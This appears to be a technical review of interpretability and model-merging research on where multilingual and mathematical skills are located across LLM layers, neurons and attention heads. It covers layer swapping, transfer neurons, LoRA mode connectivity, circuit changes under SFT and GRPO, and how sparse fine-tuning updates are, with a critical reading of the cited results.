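Developers can find many more math problems in English than in Swahili or Telugu, so they often train a model on English problems and rely on some of the improvement carrying over to other languages. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English word problems. On average, the model's MGSM score rose by 10.2 points in English but only 4.7 in Swahili. To find which layers carry the improvement over, researchers have moved layers between models and retrained a few layers at a time.

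### Three stages of processing

A common hypothesis divides a multilingual model into three stages. Early layers convert text into a form that languages largely share, middle layers solve the problem in that form, and final layers turn the result into words of the output language. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) introduced this as MWork, short for multilingual workflow. If the hypothesis is right, training in English improves middle layers that every language uses, and any remaining failures in Swahili probably arise in the early layers that process the question or the final layers that produce the answer.

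The researchers tested MWork by switching off language-specific neurons in one stage at a time and scoring models on an understanding task. Switching off neurons in the early layers lowered scores substantially in other languages but only a little in English. Switching off those in the middle layers lowered scores in every language, including English. Switching off those in the final layers made little difference, perhaps because an understanding task requires little writing.

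Language-specific neurons are also most common in the layers near a model's input and output. In *NeuronMoE*, Li and Yanaka (2026) counted 342 in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B and seven in layer 10. Shomali and colleagues compared mathematics weights across languages and found that the weights overlapped most in the middle layers.

*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens, which applies the output head to the vector at an earlier layer to see which words that vector makes most likely. In Qwen3-32B, English words dominated until about layer 55 of 64, whatever the language of the question. Between layers 6 and 55, the average vectors for an English prompt and its translation were also very similar, with a cosine similarity near 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi.

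Such high similarities can be misleading, because enormous activations like those in Qwen2.5-7B could make any two prompts look alike in the middle layers, even if their meanings were unrelated. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, used a measure that avoids most of this problem. For each sentence, they found the five most similar sentences in the same language, did the same for its translation, and checked how many neighbors matched. The match between English and each of four other languages was highest in the middle layers.

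English dominates the middle layers more strongly in some models than in others. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites a comparison in which English made up about 50% of the intermediate activity in Aya-23, a model designed for many languages, and about 70% in Gemma-2-27B. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reports that correct answers appear in the middle layers in a mix of languages, with English more dominant in Llama 3.1 than in Aya-23. The target language becomes much more common in about the last four layers.

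### Transfer neurons

If languages meet in a shared space, some part of the model must move text into it and out again. Tezuka and Inoue looked for MLP neurons that do this. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector $v_i$ to the model's running vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation $\alpha_i$. The researchers calculated an average vector $C$ for the space they wanted to reach, then scored each neuron by how much it alone moved sentences toward that average:

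$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\cos(h_k + \alpha_{i,k}v_i,\; C) - \cos(h_k,\; C)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the vector for sentence $k$ just before the MLP block. In layers 1 to 20 of 32, they looked for neurons that moved text toward the shared space, defined as the average of English sentences and their translations. In layers 21 to 32, they looked for neurons that moved text toward the average for one language. Most of these later neurons were in the final layer.

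They then switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for entering the shared space, about 0.2% of the neurons in Llama 3 8B. Translations lost much of their extra similarity compared with unrelated sentences. The table shows what happened to factual questions that the model had originally answered well, scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the right answer:

| Language | Original score | Change without transfer neurons | Change without random neurons |
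|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

The neurons clearly matter, but it is odd that turning them off hurt Dutch and Italian far more than Japanese and Korean. Tezuka and Inoue found that Dutch and Italian are close to English even in the first layers, so they should need the least help to reach an English-centered space. The neurons selected for Dutch and Italian may have a more general function. Their activity was almost unrelated to whether the text was in the language they were selected for, and 75% of the neurons in the two sets combined were in both. Scoring English questions with the same neurons off would help test this.

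### The middle layers still carry the language

Layers that represent several languages in a shared space can still encode which language a sentence is in. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* trained a simple classifier at each layer of Llama 3.2 1B to identify which of 200 languages a sentence was in. The macro F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Even in layer 8 of 16, about 98% of Spanish sentences were closer to the average Spanish sentence than to the average Portuguese or French one, although all three sets had the same content.

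This rules out a strict version of the hypothesis in which the middle layers contain only meaning. But a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, and these vectors were averages over all the tokens in a sentence, so they may retain traces of the words. Tezuka and Inoue also found that Japanese and Korean never fully merged with English in the middle layers. The division into stages therefore seems to be a matter of degree. The large activation differences that Jin and colleagues found in every layer don't contradict this division, because later layers inherit earlier changes.

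### Where two kinds of training changed the weights

Layer swapping applies the three-stage idea to fine-tuned models. Bandarkar and colleagues trained separate "experts" from Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 to 40,000 examples each. They trained the mathematics experts on English word problems, and the language experts on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. The general instructions covered tasks such as translation and question answering but no mathematics.

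The researchers then measured the average absolute weight change in each row of each matrix. In the language experts, the largest changes were in the attention matrices of the first few and last few layers, and the MLP matrices barely changed until the last few layers. In the mathematics experts, the first 16 of the 32 layers stayed largely the same, while both the attention and MLP matrices changed substantially in the last 16.

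To combine two experts with less interference, Bandarkar and colleagues first tried to thin out the mathematics update by keeping the rows that had changed most and restoring the others to their original values. This failed because they had to keep more than 70% to 80% of the parameters to preserve the improvement. Many small weight changes evidently mattered, so ranking them by size could not isolate a small set that carried the skill.

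Restoring whole layers was more useful because the restored weights were all in places where the language experts had changed most. The mathematics experts kept their improvement when their first five and last two layers were returned to their original values. The update was not much smaller, since 25 of the 32 layers (78%) remained fine-tuned.

The first five layers had barely changed during mathematics training, so restoring them unsurprisingly did no harm. Restoring the last two layers is better evidence that a large weight change can be unnecessary for a skill, because those layers are in the half that had changed.

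### The swap and its scores

To build a combined model, Bandarkar and colleagues:

1. Started with a mathematics expert.
2. Replaced its first three to five layers with those of a language expert, and also up to two of its last layers.
3. Averaged the two experts' weights in up to two layers at each boundary.
4. Averaged the weights outside the layers, such as the embedding table and output head.

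The averaged boundary layers gave no significant benefit, probably because the two experts had not trained for long enough to drift apart. With three experts of each kind, there were nine pairs per language. The table gives average MGSM scores, in percent:

| Language | Original model | Language experts | Mathematics experts | All weights averaged | Swap, default settings | Swap, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
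| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

With the default settings, the swap scored 2.9 points higher than the mathematics experts in Swahili and 2.6 higher in Telugu, but 1.2 lower in Bengali and 4.2 lower in Japanese. Both average 32.7% over the four languages. The best settings raise the swap's average to 33.7%, but Bandarkar and colleagues chose those settings by their MGSM scores. They say the method outperforms the individual experts and other merging methods by 10% on average, though this is not true when it is compared with the mathematics experts alone.

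The best swapped model scored 37.2% in Swahili, and the best mathematics expert scored 32.8%. This comparison favors the swap because its best model was picked from nine pairs with many possible settings, while there were only three mathematics experts to pick from.

For Swahili, the researchers also trained single models on the mathematics and Swahili data together. These averaged 32.1%, almost the same as the default swap, and the best reached only 32.8%. The swap's main practical advantage over this mixed training is that developers can try many combinations without retraining.

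The pattern across languages fits the three-stage hypothesis. Telugu, the original model's weakest language, tended to do better with more layers from the language expert, while Japanese did best with close to the minimum. A model that already handles Japanese fairly well would gain less from new early layers. Bandarkar and colleagues also suspect that their Japanese experts were weak, which would lower the swapped models' scores whether or not the hypothesis is right.

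### Later tests of layer swapping

Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with four instruction-tuned models of seven or eight billion weights, including Qwen2.5-7B. The models' average MGSM score across Swahili, Bengali and Telugu was 19.0% before training, 20.4% after training on mixed data and 21.5% after layer swapping. Layer swapping was the best method they tried, but it beat mixed training by only 1.1 points.

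The same study tested the layers more directly by training only some of them on English mathematics. Scores on the English version of MGSM, averaged over the four models, were:

| Layers trained | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| First eight and last four | 78.2% |
| All the layers in between | 79.8% |
| All | 80.1% |

The middle layers account for nearly all of the improvement, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But the total improvement is only 1.7 points, or about four problems per model. There were also about twice as many middle layers as outer ones, so a fairer test would train equal numbers.

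*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah, 2026) used much more training. Reasoning models usually write out their reasoning in English, even when the question is in another language. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base to reason in French, German, Spanish, Chinese, Swahili or English, each on about 10 billion tokens. They also trained versions that received questions in the five non-English languages but reasoned in English.

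They then copied layers 13 to 22, out of 36, from the English model into each of the others (layers 13 to 20 for Chinese). The table gives average scores on tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and code:

| Language | Reasons in the language | With English middle layers | Reasons in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
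| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

The swapped models kept reasoning in the target language. They closed 27% of the gap in Chinese, 60% in Swahili, and most or all of it in the three European languages. This evidence is stronger than in the earlier studies because every language improved and Lasbordes and colleagues repeated each test at least 10 times with different random seeds.

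As a control, they also copied the same layers from the German and Chinese models into the French one. This gave scores of 72.1 and 72.3, no better than the French model's own 72.4, so inserting middle layers from another language's model doesn't help in itself. The English middle layers seem to contain a better-trained version of the skill, in a form that French layers can use.

The layers outside the swap matter even more for Swahili. The English model scored 38.0 on Swahili questions, while the swapped Swahili model, which has the same layers 13 to 22, scored 69.1. However, the swapped model's other layers had been trained on Swahili mathematics, science and code, so they could have added problem-solving skill as well as better Swahili.

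Models still have trouble reading non-English questions after this training. Lasbordes and colleagues found that every non-English model scored higher when given the questions in English, although this fine-tuning had included no English. The difference was 1.3 points for the Spanish model and 5.5 for the Swahili one. This fits the idea that something is lost in the early layers when the question is in a language the model handles less well.

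### Drawing a line between two adapters

Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, approached the question differently. They trained one LoRA adapter on a task in English and another on the same task in a target language, then tested mixtures of the two in the target language. If $\theta_{\text{en}}$ and $\theta_{\text{tgt}}$ are the adapters' weights, each mixture is

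$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{en}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tgt}}$$

They scored 11 mixtures of the two adapters, from $\alpha = 0$ (only English) to $\alpha = 1$ (only the target language). Two fine-tuned models have linear mode connectivity if performance stays good all along the straight line between their weights. Researchers take this as a sign that both models reached the same general solution.

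The barrier measures how far performance falls below what the two ends would suggest:

$$B = \sup_\alpha \left[(1-\alpha)M(\theta_{\text{en}}) + \alpha M(\theta_{\text{tgt}}) - M(\theta_\alpha)\right]$$

$M$ is the task score, and $\sup$ is the largest value over the mixtures. Suppose the English adapter scores 0.50, the target-language adapter 0.60 and the halfway mixture 0.45. A straight line between the two adapters' scores is at 0.55 halfway, so the gap there is 0.10. If no mixture has a larger gap, the barrier is 0.10.

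Other paths can give the same barrier without a dip:

| Path | English adapter | Halfway | Target-language adapter | Line at halfway | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Dip | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Late rise | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Steady rise | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues count a pair as connected only if the path has no dip and the English adapter does as well as the target-language one. Of the four examples, only the flat path qualifies. The steady rise also has no dip, but it fails because the English adapter is much worse. Their definition therefore depends on both how well the adapters mix and whether English training was good enough.

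### Language understanding connects, mathematics does not

Lee and colleagues trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, using 5,000 examples for each adapter. They tested two language understanding tasks, XNLI (sentence pairs) in nine languages and XQuAD (questions about a passage) in eight. Nearly all the paths were flat, so English training was almost as good as training in the target language for these tasks. The few exceptions, such as Swahili on XNLI and Thai on XQuAD, rose slightly toward the target-language adapter.

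For mathematics, they required the target-language adapter to beat the original model, because a weaker adapter would not be a useful standard. Only four of 27 model-language pairs passed: Llama in Bengali, and Qwen in Bengali, Swahili and Thai. In the other 23, fine-tuning on mathematics in the target language lowered the score by up to 16.8 points. The instruction-tuned models were often already better than this small amount of training could make them.

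None of the four remaining pairs was connected. For Llama in Bengali and Qwen in Thai, performance dipped between adapters of similar quality. For Qwen in Bengali and Swahili, performance rose toward the target-language adapter, more steeply in Swahili.

The contrast with language understanding is large, but the tests differ in more than subject. XNLI requires a single label, whereas small losses can build up over a long mathematical solution. The barrier is also the largest of several noisy gaps, so chance is more likely to inflate it on MGSM's 250 problems than on XNLI's 5,000 examples. Noise alone probably can't explain the average barrier of 0.102, but it could explain much of a small change in it.

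The use of LoRA adds another complication. If the researchers averaged the adapters' $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, as their formula suggests, the halfway mixture changes the model's weights by

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right)$$

Averaging the two full weight changes would instead give $\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$. The extra products each combine one matrix from one adapter with one from the other, and could create a barrier that full fine-tuning would not have. But this cannot easily explain why mathematics differs from the other tasks, since the procedure was the same for all.

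### Retraining one third of the layers

Lee and colleagues then divided the layers into early, middle and final thirds. Starting from the English adapter, they retrained one third on 500 mathematics problems in the target language and kept the rest fixed. Retraining either the early or the middle third connected three of the four pairs. Qwen in Swahili remained unconnected in both cases, although its path became less steep. Retraining the final third helped least, and it failed most clearly for Llama in Bengali.

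Retraining the middle group still worked well when it was expanded to 60% or 70% of the layers, while retraining the early group helped less as that group shrank. The most useful early layers may therefore be the ones closest to the middle.

Training some layers may fix a failure that those layers didn't cause. The 500 examples contained both Bengali text and mathematics, so the early layers could have learned to read Bengali better or to prepare the math problem better for the later layers. If training either of two thirds of the layers can repair the same failure, we also can't tell from the result which third caused it.

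To separate language from mathematics, Lee and colleagues trained the early third on 500 ordinary sentences in the target language, and the middle third on 500 English mathematics problems. The table gives MGSM accuracy with the barrier in parentheses:

| Model and language | English adapter | Early third, target-language text | Middle third, English mathematics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Bengali | 0.460 (0.110) | 0.440 (0.092) | 0.456 (0.104) | 0.452 (0.082) |
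| Qwen, Bengali | 0.488 (0.062) | 0.476 (0.066) | 0.572 (0.034) | 0.496 (0.056) |
| Qwen, Swahili | 0.228 (0.162) | 0.256 (0.142) | 0.216 (0.162) | 0.228 (0.156) |
| Qwen, Thai | 0.696 (0.074) | 0.652 (0.044) | 0.668 (0.036) | 0.656 (0.042) |
| Average | 0.468 (0.102) | 0.456 (0.086) | 0.478 (0.084) | 0.458 (0.084) |

They conclude that the middle layers matter most and that English problems alone can extend a model to a new language. The accuracy figures give little support for this. The rise from 0.468 to 0.478 is a net gain of 10 correct answers out of 1,000, and it comes entirely from Qwen in Bengali, which gained 21 while the other three model-language pairs lost a total of 11.

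Using ordinary text for the early layers raised accuracy only in Swahili, where Qwen solved seven more of the 250 problems. That would make sense if Qwen's main difficulty in Swahili is reading the question, but the gain could also be chance.

The barrier can fall even when the model gets worse. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-1.7B in eight languages. Training the early third on target-language text halved the average barrier, from 0.029 to 0.014, but accuracy fell from 0.367 to 0.276. A worse English adapter lowers the start of the straight line used to calculate the barrier, so the same mixtures can fall less far below it. Training the middle third on English mathematics raised accuracy slightly, to 0.379.

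The experiments lack an important control, which is training the early or final third of the layers on the same 500 English problems. If that worked as well as training the middle third, the benefit would come from more mathematics practice and not from which layers were trained. Tests with full fine-tuning, and with more languages where target-language training clearly helps, would show whether the contrast between tasks holds beyond these four pairs.

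### Do the final layers matter?

Layer swapping takes the last two layers from the language expert, while Lee and colleagues found that retraining the final layers helped least. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the swap also worked in settings that took no final layers directly from the language expert. It always used at least three of that expert's early layers.

"Final layers" also means different things in the two studies. In Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues' final third has 10 layers, and a default swap would take eight of them from the mathematics expert. Those layers are in the half of the model that changed most during mathematics training. Lee and colleagues suggest that retraining the final layers helps little because they still receive a poor representation from the earlier layers.

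The test may miss much of what the final layers do. MGSM scores the number at the end of a solution, so a model that answers a Bengali question in English can still get full marks. Lasbordes and colleagues measured the language of the reasoning separately. When they copied English layers into the French model, it kept reasoning in French if the copied layers were all within the first 23, but often switched to English if they extended further. In the Chinese model, copying layers 13 to 22 made about 60% of the solutions switch to English partway through, so the researchers stopped at layer 20.

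Tamo and colleagues corrected the output language of Qwen3-32B by retraining only its last two layers on multiple-choice business questions with written-out reasoning in five languages. When the instructions were in English and the MGSM question was in another language, the share of answers in the question's language rose from 7% to 99%. When the whole prompt was in one language, the share rose from 66% to 99%.

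In that single-language setting, MGSM accuracy also rose, from 66.6% to 86.8%. Retraining on business questions is unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics, so the improvement probably came from clearer or more complete answers. Final layers can therefore affect a mathematics score even if the calculation happens in earlier layers.

Researchers could test this by repeating Lee and colleagues' experiment and counting a solution as correct only if both the number and the language are right. If retraining the final third then helped much more, the original result would mainly reflect the fact that MGSM doesn't check a solution's language.

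## Why different training recipes give different locations in the same base model

Two models fine-tuned from the same base can give different locations for the same ability. Jin and colleagues found this in their three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-13B, each of which had its own training recipe. The table gives the overlap, in percent, between each version's top 1% of channels by activation difference from the base model and its top 1% by weight change:

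| Fine-tuned model | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-13B | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 18.8 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| WizardLM-13B | 30.0 | 36.2 | 32.4 |

The overlap depends heavily on the recipe and much less on the subject. It is also a poor guide to how much a model learned. WizardMath has the lowest overlap on mathematics, but it scored 63.6% on a mathematics test, compared with 34.0% for Tulu-2-DPO.

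The small differences between subjects are unsurprising, because each model has only one weight-change mask and its activation masks for the three subjects share 82% to 89% of their channels. Two masks that share 89% of their channels can differ by at most 11 percentage points in their overlap with a third mask.

### The same channels shift, but different ones were retrained

Jin and colleagues also compared the shifted channels between fine-tuned models. For the same subject, the masks of all three LLaMA-2 models overlapped heavily. They conclude that the base model already has a stable set of channels for each ability, and that fine-tuning mostly reuses these channels.

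This is consistent with the table because two recipes can retrain different channels and still shift the same ones. Suppose that WizardLM and WizardMath had exactly the same 25,817 shifted channels on mathematics. Of these, 7,747 would also be among the most retrained channels in WizardLM, but only 2,430 would be in WizardMath. At least 5,317 of the shifted channels would then be among the most retrained in WizardLM but not in WizardMath.

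Recipes that retrain different early channels can shift the outputs of the same later ones. A channel's output changes when its input does, even if its own weights stay the same, and a channel with large weights amplifies almost any change in its input. All three models started with the same weights, so they started with the same large-weight channels.

If this explanation is right, the shared channels may just be sensitive to weight changes, with no special role in mathematics. One could test this with little compute by adding a little random noise to the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and ranking the channels by how much their outputs shift. If the noise shifted mostly the same channels as fine-tuning did, the agreement between recipes would be weak evidence of where an ability is.

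### The effect of a shared reference model

The agreement may also come partly from comparing all three fine-tuned models with base LLaMA-2, which, unlike them, has had no training as an assistant. Channels that respond to the style of a worked answer could therefore shift in all three, whatever subject each specialized in.

The problem could be worse for Qwen2.5. Jin and colleagues found that the channels separating the mathematical model from the general one overlap substantially with those separating the programming model from the general one. The general model has had its own fine-tuning, which affects both comparisons. If $c$ is the amount by which each model's training changed a channel's output from the base value, the two activation differences are

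$$|c_{\text{math}} - c_{\text{general}}| \quad\text{and}\quad |c_{\text{code}} - c_{\text{general}}|$$

A channel that only the general model's training changed will score high in both comparisons. Suppose the three models' changes were unrelated, similar in size and heavy-tailed, so that a very large difference usually came from just one model. About half of each mask would then be due to the general model's changes, and the two masks would overlap by about 50%, compared with 1% for two random masks.

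Using separate pairs would avoid this. For example, a researcher could compare WizardMath with the base model and Tulu-2-DPO with WizardLM, then measure the overlap between the two masks. Because no model appears in both pairs, any agreement would be better evidence of a stable set of channels.

### Light fine-tuning and continued pretraining

Activation differences were typically about ten times as large in Qwen2.5-7B, which had continued pretraining, as in the more lightly trained LLaMA-2 models. After light fine-tuning, the size of the weight changes shouldn't affect the location much, because when the changes are small, doubling them all roughly doubles every activation difference and leaves both rankings unchanged. The three LLaMA-2 models must therefore differ in which weights their training changed and in which direction, as well as in how much.

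This reasoning fails for large changes. After a trillion tokens, a channel may have new weights and very different inputs, and the interaction between them becomes too large to ignore. Training longer could then change the ranking even with the same recipe.

### New attention heads after distillation, SFT and GRPO

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared recipes by looking for attention heads that become important during training. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along with a version that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1 and versions they trained themselves with SFT and GRPO. They trained on OpenR1-Math-220k, a large set of mathematics problems with written reasoning, and also ran GRPO on GSM8K.

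To find the heads, they used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection between two components contributes to a model's output. The model runs on a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" one. The score of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_v\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\right)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts. The gradient $g_v$ measures how much the final output changes when the input to $v$ changes. The method averages this gradient over $m$ steps along a path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. If a head outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the final output changes by an average of 0.5 per unit change in the input to $v$, the connection scores $(3 - 1) \times 0.5 = 1$.

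Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, dropped the weak ones, and called what remained the model's circuit. A head counts as new if it is in the fine-tuned model's circuit but not in the original's. The original model's circuit for AIME 2024, the 30-problem competition exam, contained 56 of its 336 heads. The recipes added these:

| Training | New heads | Where they mostly are |
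|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distillation | 32 | Early to middle layers |
| SFT on OpenR1-Math | 34 | Middle to late layers |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math | 19 | Spread out |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 | Spread out |

After distillation, about two-thirds of the original heads and all the MLP blocks were still in the circuit. During SFT, about half of the new heads appeared within 100 steps, and most of them stayed. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that tries out heads and keeps the useful ones.

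The type of training doesn't reliably predict the locations. DeepSeek's distillation is a form of SFT on written reasoning, but its new heads were in different layers from those of the SFT run. The five heads the paper lists as examples for SFT are all in the first 12 of 28 layers, so SFT's concentration in later layers must come from heads it doesn't list. Two of the five, L0H8 and L5H1, are also among the examples for both GRPO runs.

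The locations also depend on the base model. When Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, SFT added heads in the early and middle layers. GRPO also added many heads there after step 500, and its pattern resembled SFT's more than it had in Qwen. They hypothesize that training has more to build in Llama because it is weaker at mathematics.

### Circuits can differ without any training

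For the original model, the clean prompt contained the opening of its own answer, such as "To determine the molecular", and the corrupted prompt contained the reasoning model's opening, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". For the reasoning model, the two openings were swapped. The circuits therefore include heads that distinguish one style of opening from another, and some of the new heads may have more to do with style than with mathematics.

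The same study shows that a prompt can greatly change a model's circuit. A marker in the prompt controls whether Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning. With reasoning turned off, its circuit contained many more heads, although the weights were the same. The circuit of DeepSeek's distilled 7B model also became more complex without the marker that opens its reasoning. A comparison between recipes should therefore give every model the same text, as Jin and colleagues did.

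The cutoff can also make a gradual change look sudden. A head just below the cutoff before training and just above it afterwards counts as new, even if its score barely changed. Under GRPO, small fluctuations around the cutoff could make heads seem to enter and leave the circuit. Recalculating one checkpoint's circuit on several sets of problems would show how many heads change by chance.

### Do the new heads matter?

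Park and colleagues tested the heads by setting the outputs of about five to ten at a time to zero in DeepSeek's distilled models. For comparison, they switched off heads found only in the original model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. AMC is another mathematics competition, with 83 problems in the version used here. The scores, in percent, were:

| Heads switched off | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AMC |
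|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| New heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| Original model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the 1.5B model, the fall from 30.0% to 26.6% is one problem out of 30, and the fall on AIME 2025 is three problems. Switching off the original model's heads lowered the AMC score more than switching off the new ones. In the 7B model, removing any of the three sets of heads raised the AIME 2024 score, and removing the new heads raised it by four problems. These results don't show that the new heads in particular are the source of the distilled models' mathematical ability.

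The heads that appeared during SFT had a much larger effect. Switching off about ten of them reduced the scores on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH to almost zero. But the results table lists the model as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and its scores with no heads removed are the same as before SFT. If the researchers removed the heads from the original model, then SFT did not create their role, because the model already needed them. Some may resemble the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found in the first two layers. Removing those heads breaks a model on nearly every task.

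Park and colleagues got contradictory results when they strengthened and weakened, in the original model, the heads that GRPO on GSM8K had added. Multiplying the heads' outputs by 1.3 raised the MATH score from 56.0% to 60.2%, but halving the outputs raised it to 63.0%. Halving should have lowered the score if the heads helped with MATH problems. Both changes reduced the number of AIME 2024 problems solved from four to one.

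The study reports no ablation of random heads. A small trial with mean ablation also didn't distinguish new heads from original ones. Ablating five heads of either kind lowered the 1.5B model's AMC score from about 60% to about 50%. The study gives reasonable evidence that circuits change differently under different recipes, but little evidence that the changed heads account for what the model learned from each recipe.

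### How many weights does each recipe change?

Recipes also seem to differ in how much of a model they change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The researchers count direct preference optimization (DPO) as reinforcement learning.

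The few changed weights are spread across the model, making up a similar proportion of nearly every matrix in every layer, except the normalization weights, which hardly changed. If 20% of the weights change, spread evenly, a query channel in Qwen2.5-7B with 3,584 weights will have about 700 changed ones. Almost every channel will then have changed, so a sparse update doesn't narrow down the location of an ability by channel, head or layer.

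Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, the model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% when all the weights could change. More than 90% of its weights ended up within 0.00001 of the fully trained model's. This similarity is more informative than the test score, because training a random selection of weights might have scored nearly as well. In an earlier example, training a random 5% of Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced most of the gain on the same benchmark.

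Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, report a very different result. They compared three fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B with the base model:

| | SFT, short answers | SFT, long reasoning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | 97.83% | 97.80% | 97.81% |
| Normalization weights changed | 55.23% | 55.23% | 55.23% |
| Total size of the change | 29,462 | 29,034 | 29,134 |

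They conclude that SFT and reinforcement learning change a model about equally, and that the difference in behavior comes from the training objective.

The three columns are suspiciously similar. SFT used a learning rate 50 times that of GRPO, and both ran for about 140 steps. The learning rate sets how far a weight can move per step, so the SFT models should have moved much further. Three separate runs would also be very unlikely to change the same percentage of normalization weights to two decimal places. (The paper gives the number of changed weights as 1.44 billion, which is probably a slip for 14.4 billion.) The comparison may have picked up a difference common to all three runs, for example because it used a different base checkpoint from the one training started from. If so, we can learn little about the recipes from these figures.

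### Rounding and the learning rate

The definition of "changed" could explain much of the gap between the two studies. Mukherjee and colleagues studied models stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant digits. They treated two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001.

Near 0.02, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of 0.02 has to move by more than about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. With the AdamW optimizer, a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, or less. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which both Park and Bai used for GRPO, the weight would need at least 61 steps in the same direction. At Bai's SFT learning rate of 0.00005, it would need at least two.

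So a model's weights can seem mostly unchanged even if training moved nearly all of them slightly. The same model stored in a 32-bit format, where values near 0.02 are only about two billionths apart, would seem to have changed almost everywhere. Rounding could also explain why normalization weights look unchanged. Many are close to 1, where a weight needs to move by about 0.002 or more to reach the next value. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that would take about 2,000 steps in one direction.

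Rounding affects comparisons between runs as well. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how many of the weights changed in one run had also changed in another:

| What differed between the runs | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| Seed, data and method | 59.1% | 23.0% |

The overlap is well above chance in each case, possibly because the base model contains a partly reusable set of weights for this training. Rounding would also produce overlap. Small weights have finer rounding steps than large ones, so a small change is more likely to show up in them. Both runs started with the same small weights, so their lists of changed weights would overlap even if the training had nothing else in common. A fairer baseline would draw random weights of the same sizes as the changed ones.

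In the row for random seeds, two runs of the same recipe shared only about 60% of their changed weights. If two different recipes also shared about 60%, that overlap would not be evidence that the recipe had affected the location.

### Training on the model's own answers

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparse updates mainly to the source of the training answers. GRPO trains on answers the model has just generated (on-policy data), while SFT usually trains on answers from people or other models. Training on an answer the model was already likely to give should require only a small change.

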